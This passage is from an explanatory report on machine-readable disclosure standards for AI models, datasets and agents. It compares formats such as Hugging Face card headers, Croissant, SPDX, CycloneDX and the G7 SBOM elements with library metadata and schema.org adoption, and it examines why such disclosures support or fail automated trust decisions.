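# Why machine-readable disclosure standards for AI systems succeed or decay

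## What a machine-readable disclosure is and what a trust decision needs from it

A machine-readable disclosure is a statement about a system, made by or for its provider, in named fields that software can read without interpreting prose. A schema is the published list of those fields, with their definitions and permitted values. AI developers now publish these disclosures about models, datasets and agents. Some form the structured header of a model card, a short document on a model's uses, tests and limits. Others are bills of materials, which list the components of a system. The publisher is whoever fills in the fields, and the consumer is the program or organisation that reads the disclosure and acts on it.

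Much of the interest in these files comes from how they might be used. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from staff at the software company Red Hat, describes a program that downloads a system's card from a public address, compares it with preset safety standards and decides whether to use the system. It also proposes release gates, which would keep a system out of production if its card lacks a security contact or lists a hazard without describing what anyone has done about it. In *PASTA* (2026), the card feeds a rules-based algorithm that predicts whether a system complies with the EU AI Act. A program makes an automated trust decision when it applies a rule to the disclosed fields and admits, blocks, ranks or buys a system without human review of the case.

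EU and US law define "machine-readable" differently. *Article 2* of the European Union's Open Data Directive requires a file format structured so that software can easily identify, recognise and extract specific data, including individual statements of fact. The US government's glossary entry *Machine Readable File* and the US statute, as printed in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), both require that a computer can process the data without human intervention "while ensuring no semantic meaning is lost". A file can meet the European definition even if nobody agrees on what an extracted number means. The US definition is stricter, and no file format can meet it alone, because meaning depends on the people who produce and use the data.

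A prose report differs from a machine-readable disclosure. The Open Data Handbook's *Machine readable* gives the example of a PDF full of tables, which is digital and easy for a person to read but hard for a computer to extract figures from. Most of the system cards that AI companies publish are PDFs or web pages, according to Sidhpurwala and colleagues. A current language model can extract a score from a PDF, but the consumer then relies on the model's interpretation, and the publisher never committed to that value under that name.

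Logs are also machine-readable, but a running system writes them event by event, whereas a person chooses what goes into a disclosure. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). That duty starts in December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). An audit differs from a disclosure in who examines the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. An auditor could publish the findings in named fields, but that format would not make them credible. A disclosure describes a system but does not control it. *Policy Cards* (2025) separates documents that describe a system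 from machine-readable rules that bind it while it runs.

### An invented record and four layers

Suppose a developer publishes a model called Larkspur-2 with the record below. A company's software reads the record and admits the model if its licence is on an allowed list, its safety score is at least 0.9 and the test is under 180 days old.

| Field | Value | What the rule does with it |
|---|---|---|
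| Licence | Apache-2.0 | checks it against the allowed list |
| Base model | Larkspur-1 | nothing |
| Training data | public web text to June 2025 | nothing |
| Safety test score | 0.93 | requires at least 0.9 |
| Tester | Northgate Testing | nothing |
| Test date | 20 August 2026 | requires an age under 180 days |

On 5 December 2026 the test is 107 days old, so the rule admits Larkspur-2. It will keep admitting it until mid-February, regardless of who ran the test.

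The record can be right or wrong at four layers, from lowest to highest: syntax, vocabulary, value and truth. The syntax is right if software can parse the file and find its fields. The vocabulary is right if the schema defines each field the publisher has used. The value layer requires only that the field is filled in, while the truth layer requires that Larkspur-2 really scored 0.93 on that test.

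A validator, the program that compares a file with its schema, cannot check the upper layers. JSON Schema is a widely used language for writing schemas for JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. A schema written in it can require that the score be present, be a number and lie between 0 and 1. The validator will then catch a blank, the word "high" or a score of 93, but not a 0.93 typed in place of 0.39. Even at the vocabulary layer, it confirms only that the field's name is on the list, because the definition is written in prose that the publisher may never have read. JSON Schema's documentation page *What is a schema?* adds that a complex format will probably need a second, "semantic" round of checks. These cover relations between data elements that a schema cannot express, such as a rule that no model may list itself as its own base model. They compare parts of the record with each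 other, not with the system it describes.

The international standard ISO 8000-8 (ISO, 2015) defines three kinds of data quality. Syntactic quality is how far data conforms to its specified syntax, semantic quality is how far it corresponds to what it represents, and pragmatic quality is how far it is suitable and worthwhile for a particular purpose. *Developing a Measurement Instrument for Subjective Aspects of Information Quality* (Price, Neiger and Shanks, 2008) illustrates the same division with a salary field. The entry may obey the rule that salaries are not negative, match what the employee earns, and be useful for running the payroll. An entry can easily obey the rule but be inaccurate and of no use for payroll.

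ISO also reserves "validation" for the pragmatic test of whether data serves its intended use, while programmers use it for the syntactic test. A record that is "valid" in the programmer's sense has passed the weakest of the three tests, but a buyer who sees the word on a dashboard could understandably take it to mean more. The stronger tests take more work because someone has to look outside the file. Price and colleagues mention sampling entries and comparing them with what they describe, or with a trusted substitute such as a telephone directory. For Larkspur-2, that would mean rerunning the safety test, or at least calling Northgate.

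### Six premises

The rule's result is worth acting on only if several conditions hold that the rule does not check. A person reading a prose report also depends on most of these conditions, but may notice something odd and ask about it, which can't happen without a review step.

The first premise is that the publisher filled in the field. A record's completeness is the share of expected fields that hold a value, whether or not the value is true. Larkspur-2 fails here if its developer described the safety test in three careful paragraphs of the model card but left the score field empty, because the program cannot extract the information from those paragraphs. Filler such as "see documentation" in the training-data field is a similar problem, since it counts towards completeness but gives the consumer no useful information.

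The second premise is that the publisher and consumer mean the same thing by the field. Suppose the developer's score is the share of harmful requests that the model refused, but the company wrote its rule for the share of all requests, harmful and harmless, that a model handled properly. A model that refused everything would score 1.0 on the developer's measure and be useless to the company. The two sides may also have once agreed on what the field meant and later come to interpret it differently. Semantic drift is a change, over time or between communities, in what people take a field to mean while its name stays the same.

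Premise 3 is that translation between schemas keeps that meaning. This premise is unnecessary if both sides use one schema, but often they do not, and they need a crosswalk, a table that maps the fields of one schema to those of another. Suppose the developer's schema has two dates, one for the test and one for the last edit of the record, while the company's has a single field called "date", and the crosswalk maps the edit date to that field. If the test took place in 2024 and someone corrected a typo in the record on 20 August 2026, the rule will treat the 2024 result as recent.

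Premise 4 is that the value was true when the publisher wrote it, despite any reward for a false one. Suppose the public threshold is 0.9 and the model scored 0.88. The developer might type a better number. More plausibly, it runs the test eight times with slightly different settings and reports the best score, 0.93, which is real but misleading. Gaming means choosing a field's value for the reward it brings rather than for its accuracy. A six-field record gives even less detail than what AI companies now publish, which Brundage and colleagues say rarely has enough to show the exact conditions of an evaluation or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

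Premise 5 is that the record belongs to this artefact and is still current. In October the developer trained Larkspur-2 further and uploaded the new version under the old name, but did not update the record. Every value in it accurately describes a model that is no longer on offer. The 180-day limit does not help, because it counts days rather than changes to the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a sound audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They want findings to carry explicit conditions and to lapse automatically when those conditions stop holding. Larkspur-2's record has no such conditions. It also has no fingerprint of the file that Northgate tested and no attestation (a signed statement by an identified party that something is true of a particular artefact).

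Premise 6 is that the rule treats missing and wrong values sensibly. This is the consumer's responsibility, and small differences in the rule's wording can change which models pass. In SQL, the usual database query language, a comparison with a missing value is neither true nor false. A filter that rejects models scoring below 0.9 therefore lets a model with no score through, while a filter that admits models scoring at least 0.9 keeps it out. Wrong values can also get through. If a developer enters 61 to mean 61% and no validator has run, the model passes either filter because 61 is greater than 0.9.

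A blank field can also mean different things. The Library of Congress' *MARC 21 Bibliographic* (2006) sets out separate codes for these meanings in MARC, the format of most library catalogues. A fill character means that the cataloguer decided not to attempt a code, "u" that the cataloguer tried and could not determine it, and "n" that the characteristic does not apply to this sort of item. For a safety score, the equivalents would be a developer who declined to report, one who could not establish the result, and a weather-forecasting model to which a test of harmful chat does not apply. A sensible rule would treat these cases differently, but it cannot if they all appear as the same empty field. Rejecting every blank seems safer, but it also gives publishers a reason to enter a value even if it is unreliable.

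### Earlier attempts

Librarians already had much of this list in 2004, when Thomas Bruce and Diane Hillmann proposed seven measures of quality for metadata (data describing other data). *Defining Shareable Metadata*, from the cataloguers' training course Metadata for You & Me, lists them as completeness, accuracy, provenance, conformance to expectations, logical consistency and coherence, timeliness, and accessibility. The DLF Metadata Assessment's *Metadata Assessment Framework and Guidance* gives short definitions in which completeness requires only that the element be present, accuracy that the information be correct, and timeliness that the record change when the thing it describes changes. Those three correspond fairly closely to premises 1, 4 and 5. None of the seven measures deals specifically with a publisher who profits from a false value, perhaps because libraries seldom had that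 problem.

MARC, short for machine-readable cataloging, is the oldest of the precedents. The Library of Congress devised it in the 1960s, when it began to use computers. The Library's *What Is a MARC Record, and Why Is It Important?* explains that a computer cannot interpret a typed catalogue card, so each piece of information needs a "signpost" in front of it. For example, 245 marks the title and 260 the publication details. MARC mostly fixes the signposts and leaves the content to outside rules, such as a standard list of subject headings that requires cataloguers to file *All About Felines* under "Cats". Each record also names the organisations responsible for its content. The format is still maintained, and the Library's *MARC Standards* page listed an advisory committee meeting for July 2026. Cataloguers have training and shared rulebooks, and they gain nothing by misreporting details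 such as the page count of someone else's book.

Dublin Core was designed so that people without a cataloguer's training could fill it in. It began at a 1995 workshop in Dublin, Ohio, and its basic set has fifteen elements, including title, creator, date and rights. All are optional and repeatable, which makes a record easy to produce but also means that a record with only a title is valid. Dublin Core often serves as a shared format between institutions. Metadata for You & Me describes a collection that an institution might catalogue in a detailed archival format for its own users, in MARC for the library catalogue, and in Dublin Core for sharing with outsiders.

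Repositories commonly share records through the Open Archives Initiative Protocol for Metadata Harvesting (OAI-PMH), which dates from 2001. A repository makes its records available at a web address, in at least simple Dublin Core. An aggregator, a service that gathers records from many repositories, uses a program to collect them and later checks for new or changed ones. Harvested records are separated from the local system that helped people understand them, so *Metadata for You & Me* asks that each record be understandable on its own. In *Improving Metadata Quality*, Hillmann, Dushay and Phipps, writing from the US National Science Digital Library, add that exchanging whole records keeps harvesting simple but limits how far an aggregator can improve the records and pass on the details of its improvements. A registry of AI models would face the same limit. If it discovered that Larkspur-2's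 score was wrong, it could correct its own copy, but the developer's version and everyone else's would remain unchanged.

The closest precedent for AI records is probably schema.org, a vocabulary that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched in 2011 for website owners to embed in their own pages. A shop marks up a product with its price and average customer rating, and a search engine may then show the rating as stars beside the link. Publishers are describing their own goods, and a flattering value can bring them visitors. AI developers have a similar incentive to flatter their own systems, which MARC's cataloguers never had with the books they described.

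### What counts as success

Wide use is the easiest measure of success for standards bodies to report, but it is the wrong one for judging whether a disclosure can support a trust decision. The reason is that data quality "is always relative to intended use", as the data quality committee at Europeana, the European digital library, says in a statement quoted in DLF Metadata Assessment's *Environmental Scan*. Larkspur-2's record might work well for searching a catalogue of models by licence, where a bad record wastes a minute of the searcher's time. But a company that lets a gate act on the same record may put an unsafe model in front of its customers.

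A disclosure standard succeeds for a given decision when consumers who apply a sensible rule to its fields mostly reach the answer they would have reached if they had known the facts. It decays when they no longer do, while publishers keep producing files and validators keep passing them. A standard can also be unfit for a decision from the start, and adoption may be high in either case.

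## Disclosure formats for AI models, datasets and agents

By late 2026, at least six structured formats existed for describing an AI model, dataset or agent. Most extend an older format that served another purpose, such as tracking software licences or helping people find public data. The formats differ in the information they record, who fills them in and which programs read them.

| Format | Describes | Who usually fills it in | What reads it |
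|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face card header | a model | the person uploading it, helped by software | the site's search filters and model pages |
| Croissant | a dataset | the hosting site's software or the dataset's creator | dataset search engines and training frameworks |
| SPDX 3 AI profile | a model as part of a product | the supplier or whoever compiles the inventory | licence and compliance tools |
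| CycloneDX model card | a model as part of a product | the supplier or whoever compiles the inventory | security scanners and build systems |
| MLDCAT-AP | a model in a public catalogue | the catalogue's software | other catalogues |
| Agent card | a running agent | the agent's operator | other agents |

### Hugging Face model cards

Hugging Face runs the best-known public site for sharing AI models. A model card there is a text file whose structured header includes fields for the licence, language, training datasets, task and base model (the model the publisher built this one from). According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, publishers can fill in a web form, use a Python library or type the header by hand. Many machine-learning libraries also add fields when they upload a model. The site infers some other fields, and for many models it takes the task from a configuration file unless the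 publisher overrides it.

The header of the model card for camembert-base lists "fr" as the language, "mit" as the licence and "oscar" as the dataset. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* explains that the site uses these entries to class the model as a French one under the MIT licence, trained on the Oscar dataset. A publisher with an unusual licence enters "other" and adds the licence's name and a link to its text. A program with a list of allowed licences then has to recognise the name, reject the model or interpret the linked text.

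The header can also hold test scores. Hugging Face's documentation reproduces part of the record for Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI. The excerpt includes the model's score on ARC, a set of school science questions. The score came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran the same tests on many models.

| Field | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | Yi-34B | typed by a person |
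| Task type | text-generation | generated by tools, probably |
| Dataset | ai2_arc | supplied by the tester |
| Metric name | AI2 Reasoning Challenge (25-Shot) | supplied by the tester |
| Metric value | 64.59 | supplied by the tester |
| Source name | Open LLM Leaderboard | supplied by the tester |

The third column is not part of the record. The record gives a source for the result, but the origins of the first two fields are guesses based on how people and software normally fill them in. The metric's "type" field repeats its name, so neither field identifies 64.59 as a percentage of correct answers. To find how many worked examples the model saw before each question, a program has to extract the 25 from a label.

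Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes a newer format, still a work in progress, that keeps scores in separate files. The format requires the test dataset, task and value, but the date, source and notes on the test set-up are optional. Anyone can propose a score for any model, and the site marks it as a community result until the model's owner accepts it. A "verified" badge requires a valid token showing that the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service using a particular testing program. Scripts and agents can download the resulting rankings. The fields Hugging Face lists for these rankings include whether a result is verified, so users could ignore unverified scores. The badge would not necessarily show how many times the developer ran the test before publishing.

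Units are still a problem. One example in the documentation has a value of 20.90 and another has 0.412. The first is presumably a percentage and the second a fraction, but no listed field records the unit. A rule that requires at least 0.9 would pass the first and fail the second, although the second model did better on its own test. In the Larkspur-2 example, this happened only because someone entered 61 by mistake, but here both entries follow the instructions.

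### Croissant

Croissant describes datasets in roughly the way the card header describes models, but in more detail. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that also runs AI benchmarks, published version 1.1 in January 2026. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) builds on schema.org's vocabulary for datasets, so search engines that already read schema.org can find the records. The required fields include the name, description, licence, creator, publication date and files. Other fields describe the columns or images inside the files, so a training framework can load the data without custom code.

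Software writes many of these records. A hosting site can infer one from documentation it already has, and the Open Data Institute (ODI) has released a plugin for CKAN, the software behind many public data portals. MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant records and names Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML among the sites that embed them. Because frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow load data through the records, a wrong file address or column name tends to cause an error that somebody notices. A wrong licence can go unnoticed because the data still loads.

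The format also has a field for a SHA-256 checksum, a fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents. MLCommons strongly recommends checksums for versioned datasets because they let a program confirm that it has downloaded the file the record describes. But the two checksums in the specification's opening example are 32 characters long, and a SHA-256 checksum in the same notation has 64. The values probably come from MD5, an older algorithm that produces 32-character checksums. A validator that requires only text in this field would accept the example, but a program that used the checksums to verify downloads would reject the correct files.

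Version 1.1 added fields for a dataset's processing history, consent categories such as "Non-Commercial Use", and detailed usage rules. MLCommons expects agents to use these fields to check automatically whether they may use a dataset for a given purpose. Agents can do this, but they would be checking the permissions the publisher states, not whether the people in the data agreed to them.

A responsible-AI extension covers topics such as collection methods, intended uses and limitations. According to MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification*, the vocabulary came from an analysis of documentation already used by sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face. Much of the content is prose, and a simple rule can check only whether a prose field is blank. For example, according to the guidance in an online checker branded for NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, authors should explain whether an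 imbalance in their data was intentional and what effect they expect it to have.

### SPDX and CycloneDX

SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security group OWASP, are the two main formats for software bills of materials, and both can now describe AI models. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2025) recounts how an open working group extended SPDX over 82 meetings. The group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36, prioritizing adoption over comprehensiveness. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, groups these fields into two profiles, one for AI and one for datasets.

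In an early version of the SPDX 3.0 AI profile, only five of the twenty fields were mandatory. nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists these as the supplier, download location, version, purpose and release time. All fifteen AI-specific fields, including limitations, training information and test metrics, were optional, so a supplier could produce a conforming record that contained nothing about how the model behaved.

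SPDX's *AI*, for version 3.0.1, also requires each AI package to have exactly one "declared" and one "concluded" licence. The declared licence is the one the publisher stated, and the concluded licence is the one the record's author believes applies. Recording both is useful because any disagreement between them stays visible. The test metrics have no such pair of fields.

A metric in SPDX is a name and a value. In a sample record from the SPDX AI Working Group, an invented sentiment classifier has "f1" (a common accuracy measure) with the value 0.4669192. The entry does not identify the test data, so a consumer can't tell whether the score is good for that test. Another field records safety risk, graded by the EU's method for general product safety. According to SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment*, these categories differ from those in the AI Act, so a model with "high" in this field is not necessarily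 high-risk under the Act.

The format is still changing. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 in January, with new profiles for safety, services, hardware and other parts of the supply chain. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists security for AI agents among the plans for a second candidate. ISO's draft revision of its SPDX standard also includes the AI and dataset profiles.

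In CycloneDX, a model is a component of type "machine-learning-model" with an optional model card. The card has sections for the model's parameters, measured performance, and considerations such as intended uses and technical limitations. Training data can have its own entry, and *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for the checking tool sbomqs, treats each training dataset as a separate component.

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compares what SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 can record about a model. Both have places for its name, identifier, version and licence. The paper found that only CycloneDX has a clear place for a fingerprint of every file, and that neither format has a place for the model's quantization. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, which can change the model's answers. A company that runs a quantized copy might therefore be relying on scores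 from the full version without knowing it.

### MLDCAT-AP and agent cards

MLDCAT-AP is a format for describing machine-learning models in public catalogues. It extends DCAT-AP, the EU's profile for describing datasets on public data portals. The release history on Interoperable Europe, the EU's portal for shared public-sector standards, shows each version moving closer to the AI Act. Version 2.0.0 added risk and data quality in June 2024, and version 2.1.0 added benchmarks, hardware and environmental impact in February 2025. Version 3.0.0, from September 2025, added elements to match the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but a catalogue record does not replace the documentation form that accompanies the code.

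In a pilot that ended in August 2025, AI4EOSC, a platform for scientific AI models, automatically converted its existing metadata to MLDCAT-AP, with no work required from its users. This makes the standard easy to adopt, but automatic conversion can only carry over what users had already entered.

Agent cards describe running services. They are part of Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google launched in April 2025 and handed to the Linux Foundation that June. An operator publishes the card at a standard address on its website. The card contains the agent's name, provider, version, network address, accepted login methods and a list of skills described in ordinary language. Another agent reads it to decide whether to send a task and how to connect.

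The card's standard fields don't include test results or the name of the underlying model. An operator can sign the card, which helps show who published it, but can also replace the model without changing the card. Of the six formats, programs are probably most likely to act on this one without human review, and it contains some of the weakest evidence about how a system behaves.

### The G7 minimum elements

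On 12 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries, together with the European Commission, published a list of what a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group developed the list between August 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't define a file format, so a supplier could put the elements in an SPDX or CycloneDX file. The AI elements add to those for ordinary software, which US and allied agencies revised in July in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

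There are 50 elements in seven clusters. The working group does not separate facts from judgements, but its definitions make a rough division possible.

| Cluster | Elements | Tools can record | People have to state or judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata about the SBOM | 10 | tool name and version, format, timestamp | who counts as the author |
| System | 9 | software components, version, timestamp | intended application area, how the system uses data |
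| Models | 13 | fingerprint and its algorithm, model size | known weaknesses and limitations |
| Datasets | 10 | fingerprint, file format, statistics | origin, sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | 2 | software dependencies | which hardware list applies |
| Security | 4 | links to known vulnerabilities | which controls are in place, compliance with standards |
| Performance indicators | 2 | uptime, response time | which security metrics to report |

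The division is clearest in the models cluster. A build tool, the software that assembles a product from its parts, can compute a fingerprint of the model file, and anyone with the same file can repeat the calculation. But the model's description should also include its "known weaknesses and limitations", and the developer has to decide what counts as a weakness. A developer that looks harder for weaknesses will have a longer list, so a rule that penalised long lists would favour developers who had looked less.

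Some elements are factual but hard for a tool to observe. For example, a dataset's origin includes whether the developer crawled the web or signed a commercial agreement. This usually happened long before anyone built the product, so a buyer mostly has to rely on what the developer says.

The definitions handle missing information better than most. The SBOM's author should mark the fingerprint as unknown if they have no access to the model file, and the version as unknown if the producer doesn't give one. This matters because the author and the producer may be different organisations. For example, a buyer could compile an SBOM for a supplier's model, and the unknown entries would show which facts the buyer could not obtain.

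Other definitions are much looser. The element for a model's training methods gives a link to documentation, such as a model card, as an example. A supplier could fill it in with only the address of a PDF. The element for security metrics gives robustness as an example but does not specify a test or a scale, so Larkspur-2's developer could report its 0.93 there without defining it.

The working group also considered an element for autonomy, meaning how far a system makes decisions by itself. It acknowledged that autonomy mattered for security, especially with agents, but left the element out, noting that jurisdictions might treat autonomy differently. The omission is serious for a company choosing an agent. SPDX already has a simple field for whether a human takes part in an AI system's decisions.

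The G7 list is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts it with parallel duties under the EU AI Act, which will bind companies once they take effect. ANSSI, the French agency that took part, expects changes as the technology develops, according to its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). The working group cautions that an SBOM for AI is not enough to improve security and needs to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners. Vulnerability scanning is a narrower use than deciding whether to trust a model. It mainly requires a list of the components present, which build tools are good at recording.

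### Unfinished efforts at NIST and NISO

The US standards agency NIST is trying to produce a common template. In July 2026 it published *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which it calls a "zero draft" because it is meant to feed into the international standards process. NIST took comments until 16 September and calls the next revision "possibly final" on its project page. A US committee would then have to propose the text to the international committee on AI standards, which could accept, change or reject it. Any resulting standard would be voluntary.

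The draft has seven main fields for datasets and eight for models. Each template requires only one field, which must identify the dataset or model well enough for someone to tell whether a given dataset or model is the one described. Model evaluation is optional. Any field may contain free text, structured values, links or smaller fields, so a program might be unable to compare anything in two conforming documents. The draft recommends accuracy but does not require it.

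Profiles would provide more detail by adding smaller fields or making optional ones mandatory for a particular use. A profile for medical datasets, for example, might require a privacy policy. The draft includes a default profile, and anyone may write another. This could bring back some of the variety that a common template is supposed to reduce.

The draft excludes whole systems because NIST considers documentation practices for them less mature. It defines a model as only the architecture and trained parameters, without the filters that often screen its output. But companies usually buy or build services that include such filters, and these services can behave very differently from the model alone. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, had asked for clearer guidance on systems in response to an earlier outline, as CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology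 calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports.

In October, NISO (2026), the US standards body for libraries and publishing, announced a 12-month pilot to develop and test a minimum set of metadata for tracking where content came from when AI systems retrieve scholarly work. Publishers want this because readers increasingly get answers from AI systems without visiting the publisher's site, and the systems often cite sources unreliably. The metadata would describe the articles and data passing through an AI system, but would not help a buyer judge the system itself.

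### One format or several

Disclosure formats vary because different groups started from different formats, and extending a format that people already use is easier than persuading them to adopt a new one. Rajbahadur and colleagues note that organisations often prefer SPDX for licences, provenance and governance, and CycloneDX for vulnerabilities and automated security. Formal standardisation is also slow. They estimate that an ISO standard takes 24 to 36 months, and several generations of models may be released in that time.

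The main arguments for a single format are that it would reduce effort and make disclosures easier to compare. Industry representatives told NIST that common documentation would take less time and expertise to write and use. At present a developer may enter the same licence in a Hugging Face header, an SPDX file and a CycloneDX file, then correct one and forget the others. A consumer that accepts all three has to map fields between them, which can introduce more errors. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) describes the existing guidelines and templates as "not clearly aligned".

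The programs that read these files need different information. A training framework needs column definitions, a security scanner needs component versions, and an agent needs a network address. A format that held all of these in detail would be long, and most publishers would leave most of it blank. The SPDX group cut its list by about two thirds because it worried about adoption. NIST's draft keeps its list short by using broad fields, which give programs little to compare.

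The stronger case is for several formats that share definitions for the few fields a trust rule compares. This can work for licences. Croissant recommends identifying them by addresses from a known list, such as SPDX's, so a program can recognise the same licence in both formats. Shared definitions for test scores are much less developed. Hugging Face's newer format identifies the test but not the unit, SPDX's metric entry has a name and a value, and the G7 element lets whoever writes the record choose the test.

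## Adoption and the record of schema.org

Ten years before schema.org began, the writer Cory Doctorow, in *Metacrap* (2001), argued that reliable metadata would never cover the web. Doctorow imagines washing-machine makers agreeing on fields for capacity, energy use and price, so that a shopper's software can find every machine that fits. The essay gives seven reasons why this will not happen:

- People lie, because a false description can win attention or money.
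- People are lazy, and skip fields that a single click would fill.
- People are "stupid", and make careless errors even when the errors cost them sales.
- People are poor observers of their own behaviour, so they describe it badly.
- Schemas aren't neutral, since each maker prefers the fields that flatter its own products.
- Metrics influence results, because any shared yardstick favours whatever scores well on it.
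- There is more than one way to describe something, and reasonable people can disagree about it forever.

Doctorow still saw a use for metadata, but trusted what a program could observe more than what people declared. When the ratings company Nielsen asked families to log what they watched, they reported a lot of *Masterpiece Theater* and *Sesame Street*. Boxes that recorded the channel showed much less flattering viewing habits. Google's early ranking method also relied on observation, counting how many other pages linked to a page rather than using the owner's description of it.

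Schema.org is a good test of these predictions because many website owners use it to describe themselves and their own goods. Adoption is the number or share of possible publishers who use a schema or a particular field in it. It differs from availability, which means only that the schema and the tools for writing it exist. It also differs from completeness, which is whether publishers fill in the fields, and from correctness, which is whether the values are true. If 600 of 1,000 model developers publish a card that has a field for a safety score, adoption of the card is 60%, even if 500 of them leave the score blank and the other 100 make it up.

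### Search engines as the missing consumer

In *Evolution of Structured Data on the Web*, Guha, Brickley and Macbeth (2015) attribute schema.org's growth mainly to the programs that read its data. All three worked at Google or Microsoft, so they were describing their own project. They observe that each earlier vocabulary that spread was used by one popular kind of program. Sites published RSS feeds because portals such as My Yahoo displayed them, and contact managers and email programs exchanged vCards. A vocabulary covering every subject needed a program that read data on every subject, and only web search did.

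Yahoo, and then Google, also gave publishers something in return for markup by showing details from it in a page's search result. These details covered about ten subjects, including recipes and events, and a few hundred thousand sites took part. But each subject had its own vocabulary, and the search engines recommended different ones. Most site owners didn't add markup, and those who did often got the format wrong. In 2011, schema.org replaced these vocabularies with a single one of 297 classes (kinds of thing, such as a product) and 187 properties (the fields that describe them).

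Four years later, 31.3% of pages in a sample of 10 billion carried schema.org markup, up from 22% the year before. Guha and colleagues call adoption by site owners the key measure of success. That measure makes sense for a search engine because it can ignore bad markup and still show the page.

They also point out that other standards backed by big companies have failed, and they attribute schema.org's success partly to its design. The general rule was to make publishing easy and leave the difficulties to those who consume the data. Publishers can choose between several syntaxes, and the search engines have to read them all. Publishers also don't need a shared identifier for every person, place or song they mention. They add descriptive details, and the consumer works out whether two sites mean the same one. Schema.org has a property for linking to a well-known page about the same thing,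 but few sites had adopted it by 2015.

Software generates much of the schema.org markup. Extensions for WordPress and Drupal, two popular systems for running websites, produce it automatically, as do specialised systems such as Ticketmaster's for events. The documentation for developers who write their own markup consists largely of examples to copy and edit, because "No one reads long specifications".

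The group also added complexity late, starting each new subject with enough properties for one useful application and adding more when publishers and application builders asked for them. Sometimes the group got "carried away" and added terms that never came into meaningful use. It later removed some of these, all from large vocabularies with no strong application behind them.

This design depends on a consumer that can clean up the data. Guha and colleagues expect that web markup will usually need correction and matching before anyone can use it. Google has the staff and computing power for that, but a company that checks AI models with a short rule probably doesn't.

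### Current adoption

Adoption of structured data has kept growing. Web Data Commons, a project that extracts it from a public web crawl, found it on 5.7% of pages in 2010 and on just over half in October 2024 (Brinkmann, 2025). Other counts come from the Web Almanac's *Structured data* (2024), part of a recurring survey of how people build websites, and from W3Techs (2026), which monitors the technologies websites use. JSON-LD is now the most common syntax for schema.org.

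| Source | Date | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues | 2015 | pages with schema.org markup | 31.3% |
| Web Almanac | 2024 | pages with JSON-LD | 41% |
| Brinkmann | October 2024 | pages with any structured data | 51.25% |
| Brinkmann | October 2024 | websites with any structured data | 44.12% |
| W3Techs | February 2026 | websites with JSON-LD | 52.9% |

The rows do not form a single trend, because they come from different measures and samples. Absolute numbers vary even more. *Schema.org*, a Dublin Core reference page, gives over 45 million domains for 2024, while Brinkmann's whole crawl covered 37.4 million sites. Even so, structured data appears on a large part of the web in every count. By contrast, W3Techs found Dublin Core metadata, available since the 1990s, on 0.8% of websites.

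In June 2026 schema.org started to publish monthly figures from Google's index on how many domains use each of its terms (*Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset*, 2026). Each figure is given only as a range, such as 1 million to 10 million. In the first release, 12 of the 958 types appeared on more than 10 million domains each, while 485 appeared on fewer than 1,000, according to an analysis by the trade news site PPC Land (2026). *About Usage Statistics* notes that medical and government terms will stay rare because few sites need them, so a low count isn't always a sign of failure.

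The twelve leading types include WebPage, WebSite and BreadcrumbList, which describe a site's layout more than its subject. PPC Land attributes their spread to site software and plugins. A site owner who installs such a plugin may not know the markup exists, so much of schema.org's adoption doesn't reflect a decision to disclose anything.

Completeness can improve as adoption grows. Brinkmann reports that use of the stock-number property in product markup rose from 21% to 60% in five years. For medical markup, by contrast, PPC Land found types such as MedicalCondition on 10,000 to 100,000 domains, but most of the detailed medical properties on fewer than 1,000. Many sites using these types probably label a page as medical and add little else.

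Correctness is harder to measure. In *On using Product-Specific Schema.org from Web Data Commons*, Selvam and Kejriwal (2020) applied simple rules to about 300 million product records from a 2018 crawl. For example, a name could not be blank, "N/A" or a web address. A record passed if at least five of ten common fields were valid and its name was shorter than its description. Only 10.66% passed. This rate is a poor measure of accuracy, since a record with only four fields would fail even if all four were accurate, and a false record could pass because the researchers didn't compare records with the actual products. Their rules also left out the price.

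### How publishers followed the schema

*A Web-scale Study of the Adoption and Evolution of the schema.org Vocabulary* (Meusel, Bizer and Paulheim, 2015) compares successive versions of schema.org with public web crawls from 2012, 2013 and 2014 to examine how publishers respond when a schema changes. It covers only Microdata, an older syntax than JSON-LD, and counts each website once. The crawls contained 29,413 sites with schema.org markup in 2012, 399,139 in 2013 and 731,573 in 2014.

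Some of that growth came from the crawls themselves, which covered different sites each year. To allow for this, Meusel and colleagues calculated a normalised usage increase:

(sites using the term later ÷ (sites using it earlier + 1)) ÷ (all schema.org sites later ÷ all schema.org sites earlier)

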